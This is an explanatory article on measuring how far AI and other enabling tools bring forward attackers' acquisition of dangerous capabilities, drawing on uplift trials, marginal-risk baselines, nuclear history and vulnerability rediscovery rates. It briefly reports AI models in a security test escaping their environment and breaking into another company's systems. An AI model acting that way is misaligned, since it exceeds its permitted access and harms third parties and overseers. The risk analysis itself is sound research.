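# How a new tool changes when malicious actors acquire a dangerous capability

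## What it means for a tool to bring a capability forward

An enabling tool is a technology that makes a capability easier, cheaper or faster to acquire without being the capability itself. Examples include machines that make DNA to order and AI models that write computer code. Someone planning an attack might acquire the capability to carry it out sooner with such a tool than without it. Governments and AI companies have to judge how much sooner when they decide whether to release, delay or restrict a tool. This is hard to judge because nobody can observe what would have happened if the tool had never appeared.

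The acquisition date is the first date on which a specified kind of actor can reliably carry out a specified harmful task. A single lucky success does not count as reliable. The date is meaningless unless both the actor and the task are specified, since a state intelligence service may acquire a skill decades before a teenager does, and the teenager may never acquire it.

### Tools with two uses, and the people who misuse them

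Most enabling tools are dual use. The term used to mean that a technology had both civilian and military users, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Biology's Tectonic Shifts and Novel Risks*. In security policy it now usually refers to a concern, which *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* describes as the potential for people to misuse legitimate science and technology to develop prohibited weapons. The problem is even clearer in computer security, where a single AI model can strengthen a network's defences or attack it, as *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) points out.

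A dual-use tool may change when defenders acquire a capability as well as when attackers do. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal security test had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the break-in and reports that Hugging Face then used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days.

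Malicious actors, meaning anyone who intends to cause harm, differ too much to all acquire a capability at the same time. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) note in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that even with perfect knowledge, only something like a state could build a nuclear weapon, whereas a single person could exploit a flaw in a banking program. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) distinguishes lone actors, organised groups, insiders and states. AI gives lone actors information and helps them troubleshoot, but inexperience and the physical work still hold them back. Organised groups can pool skills and equipment to put the same information to use. Insiders can get around checks that would stop an outsider. States gain less in proportion because they could already do so much, though a modest gain may matter more in their hands.

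CSIS describes this as a ladder leaning against a gate. Every actor starts with some rungs (money, expertise, materials, access), and AI adds a few more, which may or may not close the remaining gap. Patience is also a rung. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that an actor who can pursue a goal for a long time can wait for good conditions and learn from failed attempts. An actor who gives up after six months may never finish a nine-month project, but could finish it if a tool cut the work to five months.

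### The world without the tool

A tool brings a capability forward if an actor acquires the capability earlier than they would have without the tool. The baseline date is when the actor would have acquired the capability without the tool. The time shift is the baseline date minus the acquisition date with the tool. If a group would have succeeded in March 2029 without the tool but succeeds in November 2028 with it, the time shift is four months.

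The comparison is with a world that lacks the tool but still changes over time, as people learn, prices fall and other tools arrive. Lewis and colleagues recommend judging a piece of hazardous information by how much capacity for harm it adds to what is already widely available, and also by where the field is heading, because the judgment changes if a technique is about to become much cheaper.

Biosecurity analysts reasoned this way well before large AI models existed. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016), a study by Casagrande's firm, Gryphon Scientific, assessed how much experiments that give viruses new properties change risk compared with work on unmodified viruses. Its blunt rule for the misuse of published findings was that no information risk remained if methods for achieving a dangerous trait were already in print. Under that rule, a further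 publication has a time shift of zero, meaning that it doesn't change the date when malicious actors acquire the capability.

That rule is probably too simple for some actors. A few highly sophisticated groups would likely rediscover an easy insight, so publicising it gives them little. Lewis and colleagues observe that a large number of unsophisticated actors may be unable to rediscover even an easy insight. The same disclosure can therefore bring the capability forward by almost no time for the experts and by a very long time for everybody else.

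### Where the word "uplift" came from

Uplift is the usual word for the difference a tool makes. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define harmful capability uplift as the extra ability to cause harm that a user gains from an advanced AI model, beyond what conventional tools allow. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids uplift as a main label, partly because the word presumes an improvement that the evidence does not always support. The objection is fair, since a tool can also waste people's time. Uplift is also broader than a time shift. It can be a better plan, a higher success rate or months saved, and analysts can express each as a difference or a ratio.

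The newsletter essay *Uplift* traces the term "uplift" to biosecurity discussions of how cheap DNA synthesis or published virus research might increase what bad actors could do. It cites no early example of the word, and the idea is easier to trace through the people involved. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic asked Gryphon Scientific to probe its models for dangerous biological knowledge. In *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, Casagrande (2023) told a US Senate forum that the models could supply such knowledge, but that this did not settle whether they supplied it better than a search engine or a library. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) proposed measuring this difference and called it "speedup".

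By January 2024 the term "uplift" was established. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported a trial in which 50 biology experts and 50 students did tasks written by Gryphon specialists. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. OpenAI found "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, too small to be statistically significant, and no sign that the model saved time. But each task took only 20 to 30 minutes, so the result is weak evidence about projects that last months.

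### Three things "sooner" can mean

People who say that a tool will let criminals do something "sooner" may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

Bringing a capability forward can mean that a particular actor's project takes less time. Of the effects the phrase can describe, this is the one experiments can come closest to measuring. Anthropic distinguished speeding up a bad actor's existing efforts from enabling tasks the actor could not otherwise do, and Vaccaro and colleagues likewise set apart what they call novel capability. If the actor would never have succeeded without the tool, there is no baseline date to subtract from, so the time saved cannot be given in months.

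Another claim is that the first actor of some kind succeeds earlier. This depends only on the earliest success. Suppose three groups would finish in months 10, 30 and 40 without a tool, and the tool reaches only the two slower groups and halves their time. They now finish in months 15 and 20, but the earliest success still comes in month 10. This is one reason it matters who benefits from a tool. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, argues that experts will get new biological capabilities from AI models well before novices can, so a test showing success among novices would be a late signal.

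The remaining claim is that a tool makes a capability common earlier. *The Accelerating Pace of the Democratization of Biotechnology* (Jackson, Sumner and colleagues, 2024) traced 22 laboratory techniques introduced between 1937 and 2012. Other laboratories typically repeated a new technique within a year, but people with little skill and money could use it only after 12 to 13 years (both figures are medians).

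From the same histories, Jackson and colleagues projected that a technique new in 2020 would reach low-resourced individuals in under four and a half years, and one new in 2030 in under three and a half. They acknowledge that the only recent techniques they could capture were those that had spread fast. They consider this a minor limitation, but it may be serious enough to cast doubt on the acceleration. A technique from 2010 that needs twenty years to reach beginners could not yet be in the data, so recent intervals would look short even if techniques were spreading no faster than before.

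Access to a tool may not be enough to give someone a dangerous capability. *Democratizing biotechnology requires more than availability* (2021), a reply to an earlier published version of the study, makes this objection in its title, and *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* treats the step from "biology is getting easier" to "misuse is getting easier" as a narrative that needs evidence. Software may spread faster, since criminals can buy it. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), which announces an international safety assessment, notes that underground marketplaces already sell packaged AI tools that lower the skill an attack requires.

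### Dates as probabilities

Nobody can predict the exact day a group will succeed, so a careful estimate assigns probabilities to a range of dates. Two common ways to describe these probabilities are a hazard rate and a cumulative probability curve. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. The cumulative probability curve shows the chance that the event has happened by each date. The hazard rate determines how steeply the curve climbs.

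Suppose, for illustration, that in any month when no criminal group yet has a certain capability, there is a 2 per cent chance that one acquires it. This monthly chance is the hazard rate. The chance that a group acquires the capability within twelve months is then 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22 per cent. It is less than 24 per cent because each month's 2 per cent applies only to the shrinking share of cases in which no group has acquired the capability yet. Now suppose that a tool, available from the start, doubles the hazard rate to 4 per cent.

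| Months elapsed | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | 39% |
| 36 | 52% | 77% |
| 60 | 70% | 91% |

Reading across a row gives the extra probability by a fixed date, which is 17 percentage points after a year. The time shift is the horizontal distance between the two curves, and it varies along them. The probability reaches 50 per cent after about 34 months without the tool and 17 months with it, a shift of 17 months. But it reaches 22 per cent after 12 months without the tool and 6 months with it, a shift of only 6 months. Anyone who quotes a shift in months should therefore also give the probability at which it was measured.

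A constant hazard rate is a simplification. A group that must work through several long stages has almost no chance of finishing in its first week and a good chance near the end, so its hazard rate rises. Constant rates are better suited to rare events with no obvious schedule, and analysts often express them as intervals. For example, Casagrande calculated that a deliberate act that covertly infected a member of the public would need to occur only once every 50 to 200 years to match the risk from laboratory accidents, which is a hazard rate of roughly 0.5 to 2 per cent a year. This calculation compares risks and does not forecast how often such acts will occur. It also concerns incidents rather than the acquisition of a capability.

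### What an estimate needs

An estimate of a tool's effect needs six quantities, and the order matters because a mistake early on carries through to the end.

1. The baseline date is when the actor would have had the capability anyway.
2. The speed-up is how much faster the tool makes particular pieces of work, for people with that actor's skills.
3. The bottlenecks are the steps that hold up the whole project. AI may explain uranium enrichment, as CSIS remarks, without supplying a single centrifuge. The US National Academies built a framework for assessing synthetic biology partly to find such obstacles, according to *Biosecurity Assessments for Emerging Transdisciplinary Biotechnologies*.
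4. The spread of the tool determines when it reaches people who would misuse it, which may be long after its inventors first have it.
5. The defenders' date is when the people at risk are ready. If attackers acquire the capability before then, the time in between is the exposure window.
6. The harm is the damage to expect from the change in timing, given how often attackers would strike and how much each attack would cost.

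### An invented case

A moderately skilled criminal group wants to find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself. Such flaws are valuable to attackers because the software's maker does not know about them and so has not fixed them. The group resembles an actor in one AI developer's safety rules, which set a threshold at "material uplift" for someone with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of offensive cyber work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes those rules and criticises them for never specifying how much uplift is material.

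The numbers below are round and invented, and don't indicate what current AI can do. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 exploited a previously unknown flaw along the way, and no criminal group was directing them. Months count from the start of the group's project, and each stage begins only when the previous one is complete.

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Stage 1 without the tool | 12 months |
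| Stage 2 without the tool | 4 months |
| Stage 3 without the tool | 4 months |
| Stage 4 without the tool | 4 months |
| Tool reaches the group | Month 6 |
| Effect of the tool | Stage 2 goes four times faster |
| Defenders expect to be ready | Month 25 |

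## Estimating when the capability would have been acquired without the tool

In the invented case, the baseline date comes from adding up the criminal group's four stages, which take 24 months in total without the tool. Real groups don't publish their schedules, so an analyst has to infer the date from what happened in similar cases, from how often separate people make the same discovery, or from where a trend was heading. Before using any of these methods, the analyst has to decide exactly which date to estimate.

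### Fixing the question

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the U.S. AI Safety Institute at NIST, the US standards agency, recommends that developers write "threat profiles" before they train a model. A profile names the actor, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, the tasks the model could help with, and the resulting harm. One capability may need several profiles, because a criminal organisation and a state would use automated flaw-finding differently. Each profile then needs its own estimate of when the actor would have acquired the capability without the tool.

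A careful estimate can be useless if it is made for the wrong actor. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) recalls that US government analysts in the 1980s feared the Soviet Union would break into American networks if encryption source code became public. The threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide their activities. Even a perfect estimate of when the Soviet Union would have acquired the capability without the source code would not have helped against those criminals.

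The estimate also depends on what counts as acquiring the capability. Goldstein and Sastry distinguish whether a system can do a harmful task once from how well, how reliably and how cheaply it does it. India, for example, exploded a nuclear device in 1974 but probably had no weapon it could deliver by aircraft until the late 1980s at the earliest. An analyst who doesn't say which of those events counts as acquisition leaves the date uncertain by more than a decade.

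*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) shows how to specify the question precisely. Each of its scenarios combines a level of attacker skill, a type of target and a route of attack, and they range from simple phishing to espionage with custom malware. For each scenario, the modellers first estimate the risk if attackers made no significant use of AI, then add AI and estimate what changes.

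### Choosing the comparison world

Marginal risk is the difference in risk between a world with the tool and a chosen baseline, while absolute risk is the total. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) made marginal risk a common idea in AI policy. The paper examined what open-weight models, which anyone can download and change, add to existing dangers.

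Kapoor and colleagues' framework has six steps. The analyst identifies the threat and who is behind it, then describes the risk that exists without open models and the defences already in place. The analyst then presents evidence that open models add to that risk, judges how easily society could defend against the addition, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. Those six may still be correct, but on their own they could not show that open models had increased the risk.

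Biology shows why the baseline matters. One study the framework covers found that open language models could give accurate information about pandemic-causing pathogens. Other researchers replied that the same information was on the public internet. Both observations can be true, but they lead to opposite conclusions about risk because only the second compares the model with another source. Goldstein and Sastry criticize a widely reported 2023 classroom exercise for lacking this comparison. Students got a chatbot to suggest potential pandemic pathogens, but nobody checked whether a search engine would have done as well.

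Internet search was the usual baseline in early studies of this kind, including the OpenAI trial of 2024. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists other baselines: unaided human performance, the state of the world at some past date, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. Four of the baselines in use matter most for timing.

| Comparison world | What the time shift then measures | Main weakness |
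|---|---|---|
| Internet search, no AI | The effect of all AI help | Real attackers no longer live in this world |
| Tools of a fixed year, such as 2023 | The effect of AI progress since then | Somebody has to keep the old tools available for testing |
| The developer's previous model | The effect of one upgrade | Leaves out every earlier upgrade |
| The best models already on the market | The effect of one more release | Moves whenever anyone releases a model |

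Which row to use depends on the purpose. A government planning its defences needs to know how much sooner attackers will acquire the capability because of AI as a whole, so it needs one of the first two rows. A company deciding whether to release a particular model needs the last row, because withholding the model won't delay attackers who can already download something equally good.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's guidance leans towards that last row, telling developers to account for tools that attackers already have, "such as existing models or other digital tools". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly holds in its *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) that safety frameworks are most valuable where a model is more than an equally effective substitute for existing tools.

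All four rows describe the world at a single moment, so none is enough to estimate a date. A test that compares a model with today's internet can show that the model gives an attacker an advantage today. To get a baseline date, the analyst also has to estimate when the attacker would have gained the same advantage by other means. If a cheaper machine or a rival's model would have provided it four months later, the time shift is about four months, however large the advantage was in the test.

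### When the baseline moves

By October 2025, at least six companies' safety frameworks referred in some way to risk relative to competitors, according to Williams and colleagues. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 let it adjust its safeguards if a rival released a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, as long as the overall risk of severe harm did not meaningfully increase. Meta's threshold depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. Microsoft compared its models with other available tools, including open-weight models.

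This argument makes some sense because if a rival's unprotected model already gets attackers to their goal by a certain date, a second, equally good model does little to change that date. But a company has to know that the rival's model is as capable as its own and less protected, and companies often can't observe either. Williams and colleagues add that two models with slightly different strengths may be more dangerous together than either is alone. That objection seems especially strong for timing, because an actor stuck at one stage with the first model might get through it with the second.

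*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Under the post-AI baseline, each new model can seem to add a small, acceptable risk, while the total risk grows over many releases to a level nobody would have accepted at the outset.

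Suppose the invented group with the 24-month project has access to six AI models, released one after another, instead of the single tool. Each model makes the whole project 10 per cent shorter than it was with the previous one. Suppose also that every developer has promised to hold back any model with a time shift above three months, measured against the previous model.

| Release | Length of project | Shift against previous model | Shift against no AI |
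|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.6 months | 2.4 months | 2.4 months |
| 2 | 19.4 months | 2.2 months | 4.6 months |
| 3 | 17.5 months | 1.9 months | 6.5 months |
| 4 | 15.7 months | 1.7 months | 8.3 months |
| 5 | 14.2 months | 1.6 months | 9.8 months |
| 6 | 12.8 months | 1.4 months | 11.2 months |

Every model passes the test, and the later ones pass by wider margins. Yet the project now takes only slightly more than half as long as it originally did. If the models were compared with a fixed no-AI baseline, the second release would already have exceeded the three-month limit.

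*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) connects this "boiling frog" dynamic to the lack of a shared baseline across companies. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could let total risk grow exponentially. Whether the growth would be exponential depends on how the steps combine (in the table they shrink), but limiting the size of each step does not limit their sum.

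A company can also shift its baseline by rewriting the rule. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes how Google DeepMind changed a threshold about AI speeding up AI research. Version 2.0 of its framework compared the pace of progress with the rates of 2020 to 2024 and gave a doubling as an example. Version 3.0 compares it with "historical rates", so the comparison period can move forward and outsiders no longer have a fixed period to check against.

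Fixed baselines also have a drawback. The Frontier Model Forum has argued that static thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage if their competitors keep weaker safeguards. The obvious answer is to publish both absolute and marginal risk, and at least one company has taken steps to do so. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research centre GovAI, explains that Anthropic's 2026 policy commits it to regular Risk Reports that assess overall risk as well as marginal risk. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Reporting both figures won't stop a gradual rise in risk, but it makes one much harder to miss.

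### What the nuclear record says about dates

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates risk without AI by starting from base rates (how often an event has happened in the past) and adding historical case studies and expert review. Nuclear weapons offer one of the longest records of actors trying to acquire a dangerous capability, and scholars have debated the timing of acquisition for decades.

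*The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation* (Sonali Singh and Christopher Way, 2004) used hazard rates to estimate what made a country more likely to explore, pursue or acquire nuclear weapons in any given year from 1945 to 2000. The likelihood was higher for richer and more industrialised countries and those with military rivals, and lower for those with a security guarantee from a great power. A model like this can in principle produce a baseline date, because it gives each country a yearly chance of acquisition that an analyst can combine over time.

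In *Importing the Bomb*, Matthew Kroenig (2009) used the same kind of model to study what he called sensitive nuclear assistance, which is close to an enabling tool. This meant help designing a bomb, a supply of weapons-grade material, or help building plants to make that material. States that received it were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons than similar states that did not.

The number of years by which a tool brings success forward depends mostly on the baseline hazard rate, the yearly chance of success without the tool, which is also the hardest part to estimate from the data. As an illustration with invented rates, suppose that assistance triples a country's yearly chance of success. If the chance was 1 per cent without help, the date by which success becomes more likely than not moves from about 69 years away to about 23, a shift of 46 years. If the chance was 10 per cent, the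 same tripling moves that date from 6.6 years away to 1.9, a shift of less than five years.

The data are thin because only ten states have built nuclear weapons. Suppliers also chose whom to help, and may well have favoured countries that were already serious and competent, in which case the model's estimate of the effect of help partly reflects the recipients' own ability. Alexander Montgomery (2013), in *Stop Helping Me*, argued that foreign assistance could even impede a programme. Mark Bell (2016), in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, tested the variables that this literature relies on and found that they did little to improve predictions for cases outside the data used to fit the models. This is a serious problem for estimating a baseline date, which is a prediction of that kind.

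A simpler approach is to look at how long past programmes took. Jacques Hymans, in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) and related writing, found that successful nuclear weapons programmes took about seven years on average if launched before 1970 and about seventeen if launched later. They slowed even though the underlying science became more public and industrial equipment improved. Hymans blames political leaders who interfered with their scientists and wrecked the professional culture that a complex project needs.

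Others could reasonably put more weight on export controls and sanctions, which tightened over the same period. Another likely reason is that the most capable countries went first. The average for the later group includes only successful programmes, so counting failures as very long waits would make the slowdown larger than ten years. Whichever explanation is right, the slowdown shows that baseline dates do not always move closer as technology spreads. An analyst in 1970 who extrapolated from the early programmes would have expected the next few bombs about a decade too soon.

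AI might weaken some of the causes of that slowdown. CSIS cites an argument by David Allison and Stephen Herzog that AI could reduce the need for hard-won practical knowledge in states that already have scientists, industry and civilian reactors. If so, Hymans's seventeen years would be the estimate without AI, and the time shift would be however much AI shortened it.

#### How much time did the spies save?

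The Soviet atomic bomb is the historical case that comes closest to a measured time shift. Klaus Fuchs and other spies passed American designs to Moscow, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb on 29 August 1949. The acquisition date is therefore certain, and all of the disagreement is about when the Soviet Union would have acquired the bomb without the stolen designs.

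A committee of the US Congress concluded in 1951 that the spies had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway, who had much better access to Soviet sources, estimated one to two years in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), and thought the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage. One piece of evidence is that Soviet physicists were also working on their own design, which was lighter and more powerful than their copy of the American bomb. They tested it in September 1951, 25 months after testing the copy.

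The date of the second Soviet bomb only approximates when the Soviet Union would have built a bomb without the stolen American design. The team had learned a great deal from building the first bomb, which suggests that the date without the stolen design would have been later. But copying that design also took up people who could have worked on their own, which suggests an earlier date. The Soviet project was also desperately short of uranium in its early years, and having the design did not relieve that shortage. If the uranium supply set the pace, getting a design faster saved less time than it appeared to.

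A CIA forecast offers another possible baseline. In 1949 the agency thought mid-1953 was the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb, almost four years after the actual date. Attributing that whole gap to espionage gives a shift about twice the upper end of Holloway's range. But the CIA had also underestimated Soviet industry and organisation, so part of the gap came from its forecasting error. Comparing an attacker's surprising success with what experts had predicted, and attributing the whole difference to AI, would repeat this mistake.

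### How long until somebody else finds it

When a tool gives attackers a particular discovery, such as a flaw in a widely used program, the baseline date is when they would have found it without the tool. Researchers can study this by looking at how often separate people discover the same thing. There are far more examples of this with software flaws than with nuclear weapons.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, 2017), a RAND study, examined more than 200 software flaws that a private group had found and kept secret. In a typical year, outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of such a stockpile. *Taking Stock* (Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, 2017) examined over 4,300 reported flaws in web browsers, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. It estimated that 15 to 20 per cent of these flaws were found independently by at least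 two people within a year.

The difference between the rates looks larger when they are converted to waiting times. If the chance of rediscovery is *p* in every year, the chance that it first happens in year *n* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ × *p*, and the average wait is 1/*p* years.

| Yearly chance of rediscovery | Average wait | Becomes more likely than not after | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
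| 6% | about 17 years | about 11 years | 27% |
| 20% | 5 years | about 3 years | 67% |

Two careful studies from the same year give baseline dates twelve years apart, partly because they counted different things. Ablon and Bogart could detect a rediscovery only if somebody published it, so they would have missed anyone who found the same flaw and kept it secret. Their 6 per cent is therefore probably too low for the chance that anyone else knows. Herr and his colleagues studied flaws that people had reported to the makers, often in popular products where many researchers were hunting for rewards. Those flaws may be easier to find than the ones a well-funded group hoards.

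A constant yearly chance is also a poor fit. Ablon and Bogart estimated that a secret flaw survived for an average of 6.9 years before somebody disclosed it, which implies a yearly chance of about 14 per cent rather than 6 per cent. The two figures measure slightly different things, but the gap between them is a good reason to treat 17 years as only a rough upper figure.

Either rate may also be too low as an attacker's baseline, because an attacker seldom needs one specific flaw. If any of twenty flaws would do, and each has an independent 6 per cent chance of being rediscovered within a year, the chance that somebody finds at least one of them is 71 per cent. But the rate could instead be too high, because whoever rediscovers a flaw may well be a defender, who will have it fixed so that attackers can no longer use it.

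#### Older rates in a world of AI flaw-finding

Both studies describe a time when people did most of the searching, with help from much simpler tools. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, collected the public evidence on what changed when Anthropic gave selected organisations access to its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of newly recorded flaws of high or critical severity was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May.

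These figures count discoveries, not rediscoveries. If an outsider's chance of finding any given flaw had risen in proportion to the May figure, it would have gone from 6 per cent a year to about 22 per cent, and the average wait would have fallen from 17 years to under five. The true effect could be smaller, because some of the extra finds probably came from code that nobody had examined closely before. Epoch AI also points out that the programme included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so part of the surge may reflect money and effort that could have produced similar results with earlier models.

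It makes little difference to the baseline whether the new model or the new spending led to the discoveries, because either way more searchers are going through the same code with similar tools. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had reportedly run several AI scanners over it before trying Mythos Preview. The new model found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier AI tools had already found what Mythos Preview would have found, as one would expect if rediscovery is frequent. The security company AISLE reports that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview, although recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program.

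The 2017 rates are therefore probably too low for ordinary flaws in code that AI tools can read, and an analyst who still uses 6 per cent will tend to put the baseline date too late and exaggerate the time shift. But a flaw that has survived several rounds of AI scanning may stay hidden for years, and an average rate for all flaws would be little help in estimating when someone would find it.

### Reading a baseline date off a trend

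If a capability has been improving steadily, an analyst can extend the trend to estimate when it would have reached the new tool's level. To do this for Mythos Preview, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests, which mostly measure how well a model can construct exploits, into a single index. It then fitted a straight line to the scores of leading models since early 2025.

Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend line, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Partners received Mythos Preview in early April 2026, so the central estimate is that the trend would have reached the same score in early November 2026, with an interval of July 2026 to May 2027.

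The calculation divides a model's height above the trend line by the line's slope. If a model scores 14 points above the line and the line rises by 2 points a month, the model is seven months early. If the line rises by only 1 point a month, the model is fourteen months early. A small uncertainty about the slope therefore creates a large uncertainty about the date, which helps explain why the interval is so wide. The scores also caused confusion, because some of the tests had become too easy to separate the best models and some early comparisons used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview that was indeed close to GPT-5.5.

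The seven-month figure is good evidence that the model was a real jump in writing exploits, but weaker evidence of a jump in finding flaws. Epoch AI knew of no test of finding flaws on which the best models still had room to improve, and concluded that earlier models were already very good at it. An attacker who needs both skills might gain much less than seven months if finding flaws is the bottleneck.

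Every point on the line is an AI model, so the seven months measure one model against the expected progress of other models. They are a post-AI time shift in the sense used above, and leave out how far AI had already brought forward the date when attackers would acquire the capability. The line also does not show when attackers would acquire it, because it follows the best models of the day. Anthropic at first restricted access to this one, and freely downloadable models trail the leaders by some distance.

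Finally, a single point above the trend line could be a one-off jump or the start of a steeper trend. If it was a one-off, later models fall back to the old trend and the seven-month lead occurs only once. If the trend has steepened, every later capability also arrives early, by a growing margin. When Epoch AI published its estimate in June 2026, there was too little evidence to tell which was happening, because the only newer model in the family was Mythos 5, which was modestly better and came from the same company.

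## Expressing the effect as absolute and relative uplift

Epoch AI estimated that Claude Mythos Preview came seven months ahead of trend, which is a difference in time. Experiments with people usually produce a different kind of result, such as a score 2.5 times as high with AI as without it. Absolute uplift is the difference a tool makes, in percentage points, successes or months. Relative uplift is the ratio between the outcome with the tool and the outcome without it. Both can describe the same effect correctly, but one group of attackers can be more concerning than another by absolute uplift and less concerning by relative uplift.

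### Five measures and how to convert them

Let p₀ be the chance that an actor acquires the capability by a chosen date without the tool, and p₁ the chance with it. Let λ₀ and λ₁ be the corresponding hazard rates, and m₀ and m₁ the average waits until the actor succeeds.

| Measure | Formula | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | p₁ − p₀ | Extra probability of success by the chosen date |
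| Risk ratio | p₁ ÷ p₀ | How many times likelier success is by that date |
| Hazard ratio | λ₁ ÷ λ₀ | How many times likelier success is at any moment, for an actor who has not yet succeeded |
| Time ratio | m₁ ÷ m₀ | Share of the original wait that remains |
| Difference in mean time | m₀ − m₁ | Average time shift |

If the hazard rate is constant, the chance of success within t years is p = 1 − e^(−λt). Running that backwards gives λ = −ln(1 − p) ÷ t, and the average wait is 1 ÷ λ. The time ratio is then the hazard ratio turned upside down, so a tool that doubles the hazard rate halves the average wait. (These formulas treat the rate as continuous, which is why 10 per cent a year gives a chance of slightly under 10 per cent in the first year.)

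No ratio converts into months without a baseline, as the nuclear illustration above showed.

### A thousand novices and five skilled groups

In a hypothetical example, a tool reaches a thousand novices and five skilled groups, all of whom want the same capability. "Success" means acquiring the capability, so each actor can succeed only once.

| | 1,000 novices | 5 skilled groups |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance for each, without the tool | 0.01% | 20% |
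| Yearly chance for each, with the tool | 0.05% | 26% |
| Risk ratio | 5 | 1.3 |
| Risk difference for each actor | 0.04 points | 6 points |
| Expected successes in the first year | 0.1, rising to 0.5 | 1.0, rising to 1.3 |
| Extra successes in the first year | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Hazard ratio | 5 | 1.35 |
| Time ratio | 0.2 | 0.74 |
| Difference in mean time for each actor | 8,000 years | 14 months |

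Whether novices or skilled groups are the main concern depends on how the tool's effect is measured. The risk ratio is larger for novices, but the risk difference per actor is 150 times larger for skilled groups. Novices account for slightly more of the extra successes in total, but only because there are a thousand of them. If there were fewer than 750, skilled groups would account for more, and nobody has a reliable count of how many unskilled people want to acquire the capability.

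The 8,000-year reduction is calculated correctly but is useless as a forecast. A novice with a 0.01 per cent yearly chance of success would wait 10,000 years on average, and even the reduced wait of 2,000 years is far longer than a lifetime. A more useful forecast estimates when the first of the thousand novices will succeed. If their chances are independent, that wait falls from about ten years to two. For the five skilled groups, it falls from about eleven months to eight. For all 1,005 actors together, the average wait for the first success falls from about ten months to six. The tool therefore brings the first success forward by roughly four months, even though it makes each novice five times as likely to succeed in a given year.

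The ranking changes again over ten years. By then the novices will have produced about four extra successes and the skilled groups only 0.3, because nearly all of the skilled groups would have succeeded in that time without the tool.

The example also assumes a fixed number of actors, but a real tool might change that number. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* separates efficacy uplift (attacks succeed more often) from volume uplift (there are more attacks) and target uplift (attackers can go after larger, better-defended victims). Ratios are useful here because they can be multiplied. If a tool increased the number of attackers 1.2-fold, the attempts per attacker 1.5-fold and the success rate per attempt 1.3-fold, successful attacks would rise 2.3-fold, but a trial that measured only the success rate would show a 1.3-fold increase.

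### Why the horizon matters

The risk difference and the risk ratio both depend on the date of measurement. Suppose a tool raises a single actor's hazard rate from 10 per cent a year to 20 per cent.

| Years elapsed | Without the tool | With the tool | Risk difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 18.1% | 8.6 points | 1.9 |
| 5 | 39% | 63% | 24 points | 1.6 |
| 10 | 63% | 86% | 23 points | 1.4 |
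| 30 | 95% | 99.8% | 5 points | 1.05 |

In every row, the hazard ratio is 2 and the tool cuts the average wait from 10 years to 5. But the risk ratio falls towards 1 as the horizon lengthens, while the risk difference rises to a peak of 25 percentage points after about seven years and then shrinks. Depending on the horizon, an analyst could accurately report that the tool nearly doubles the risk or that it raises the risk by a twentieth.

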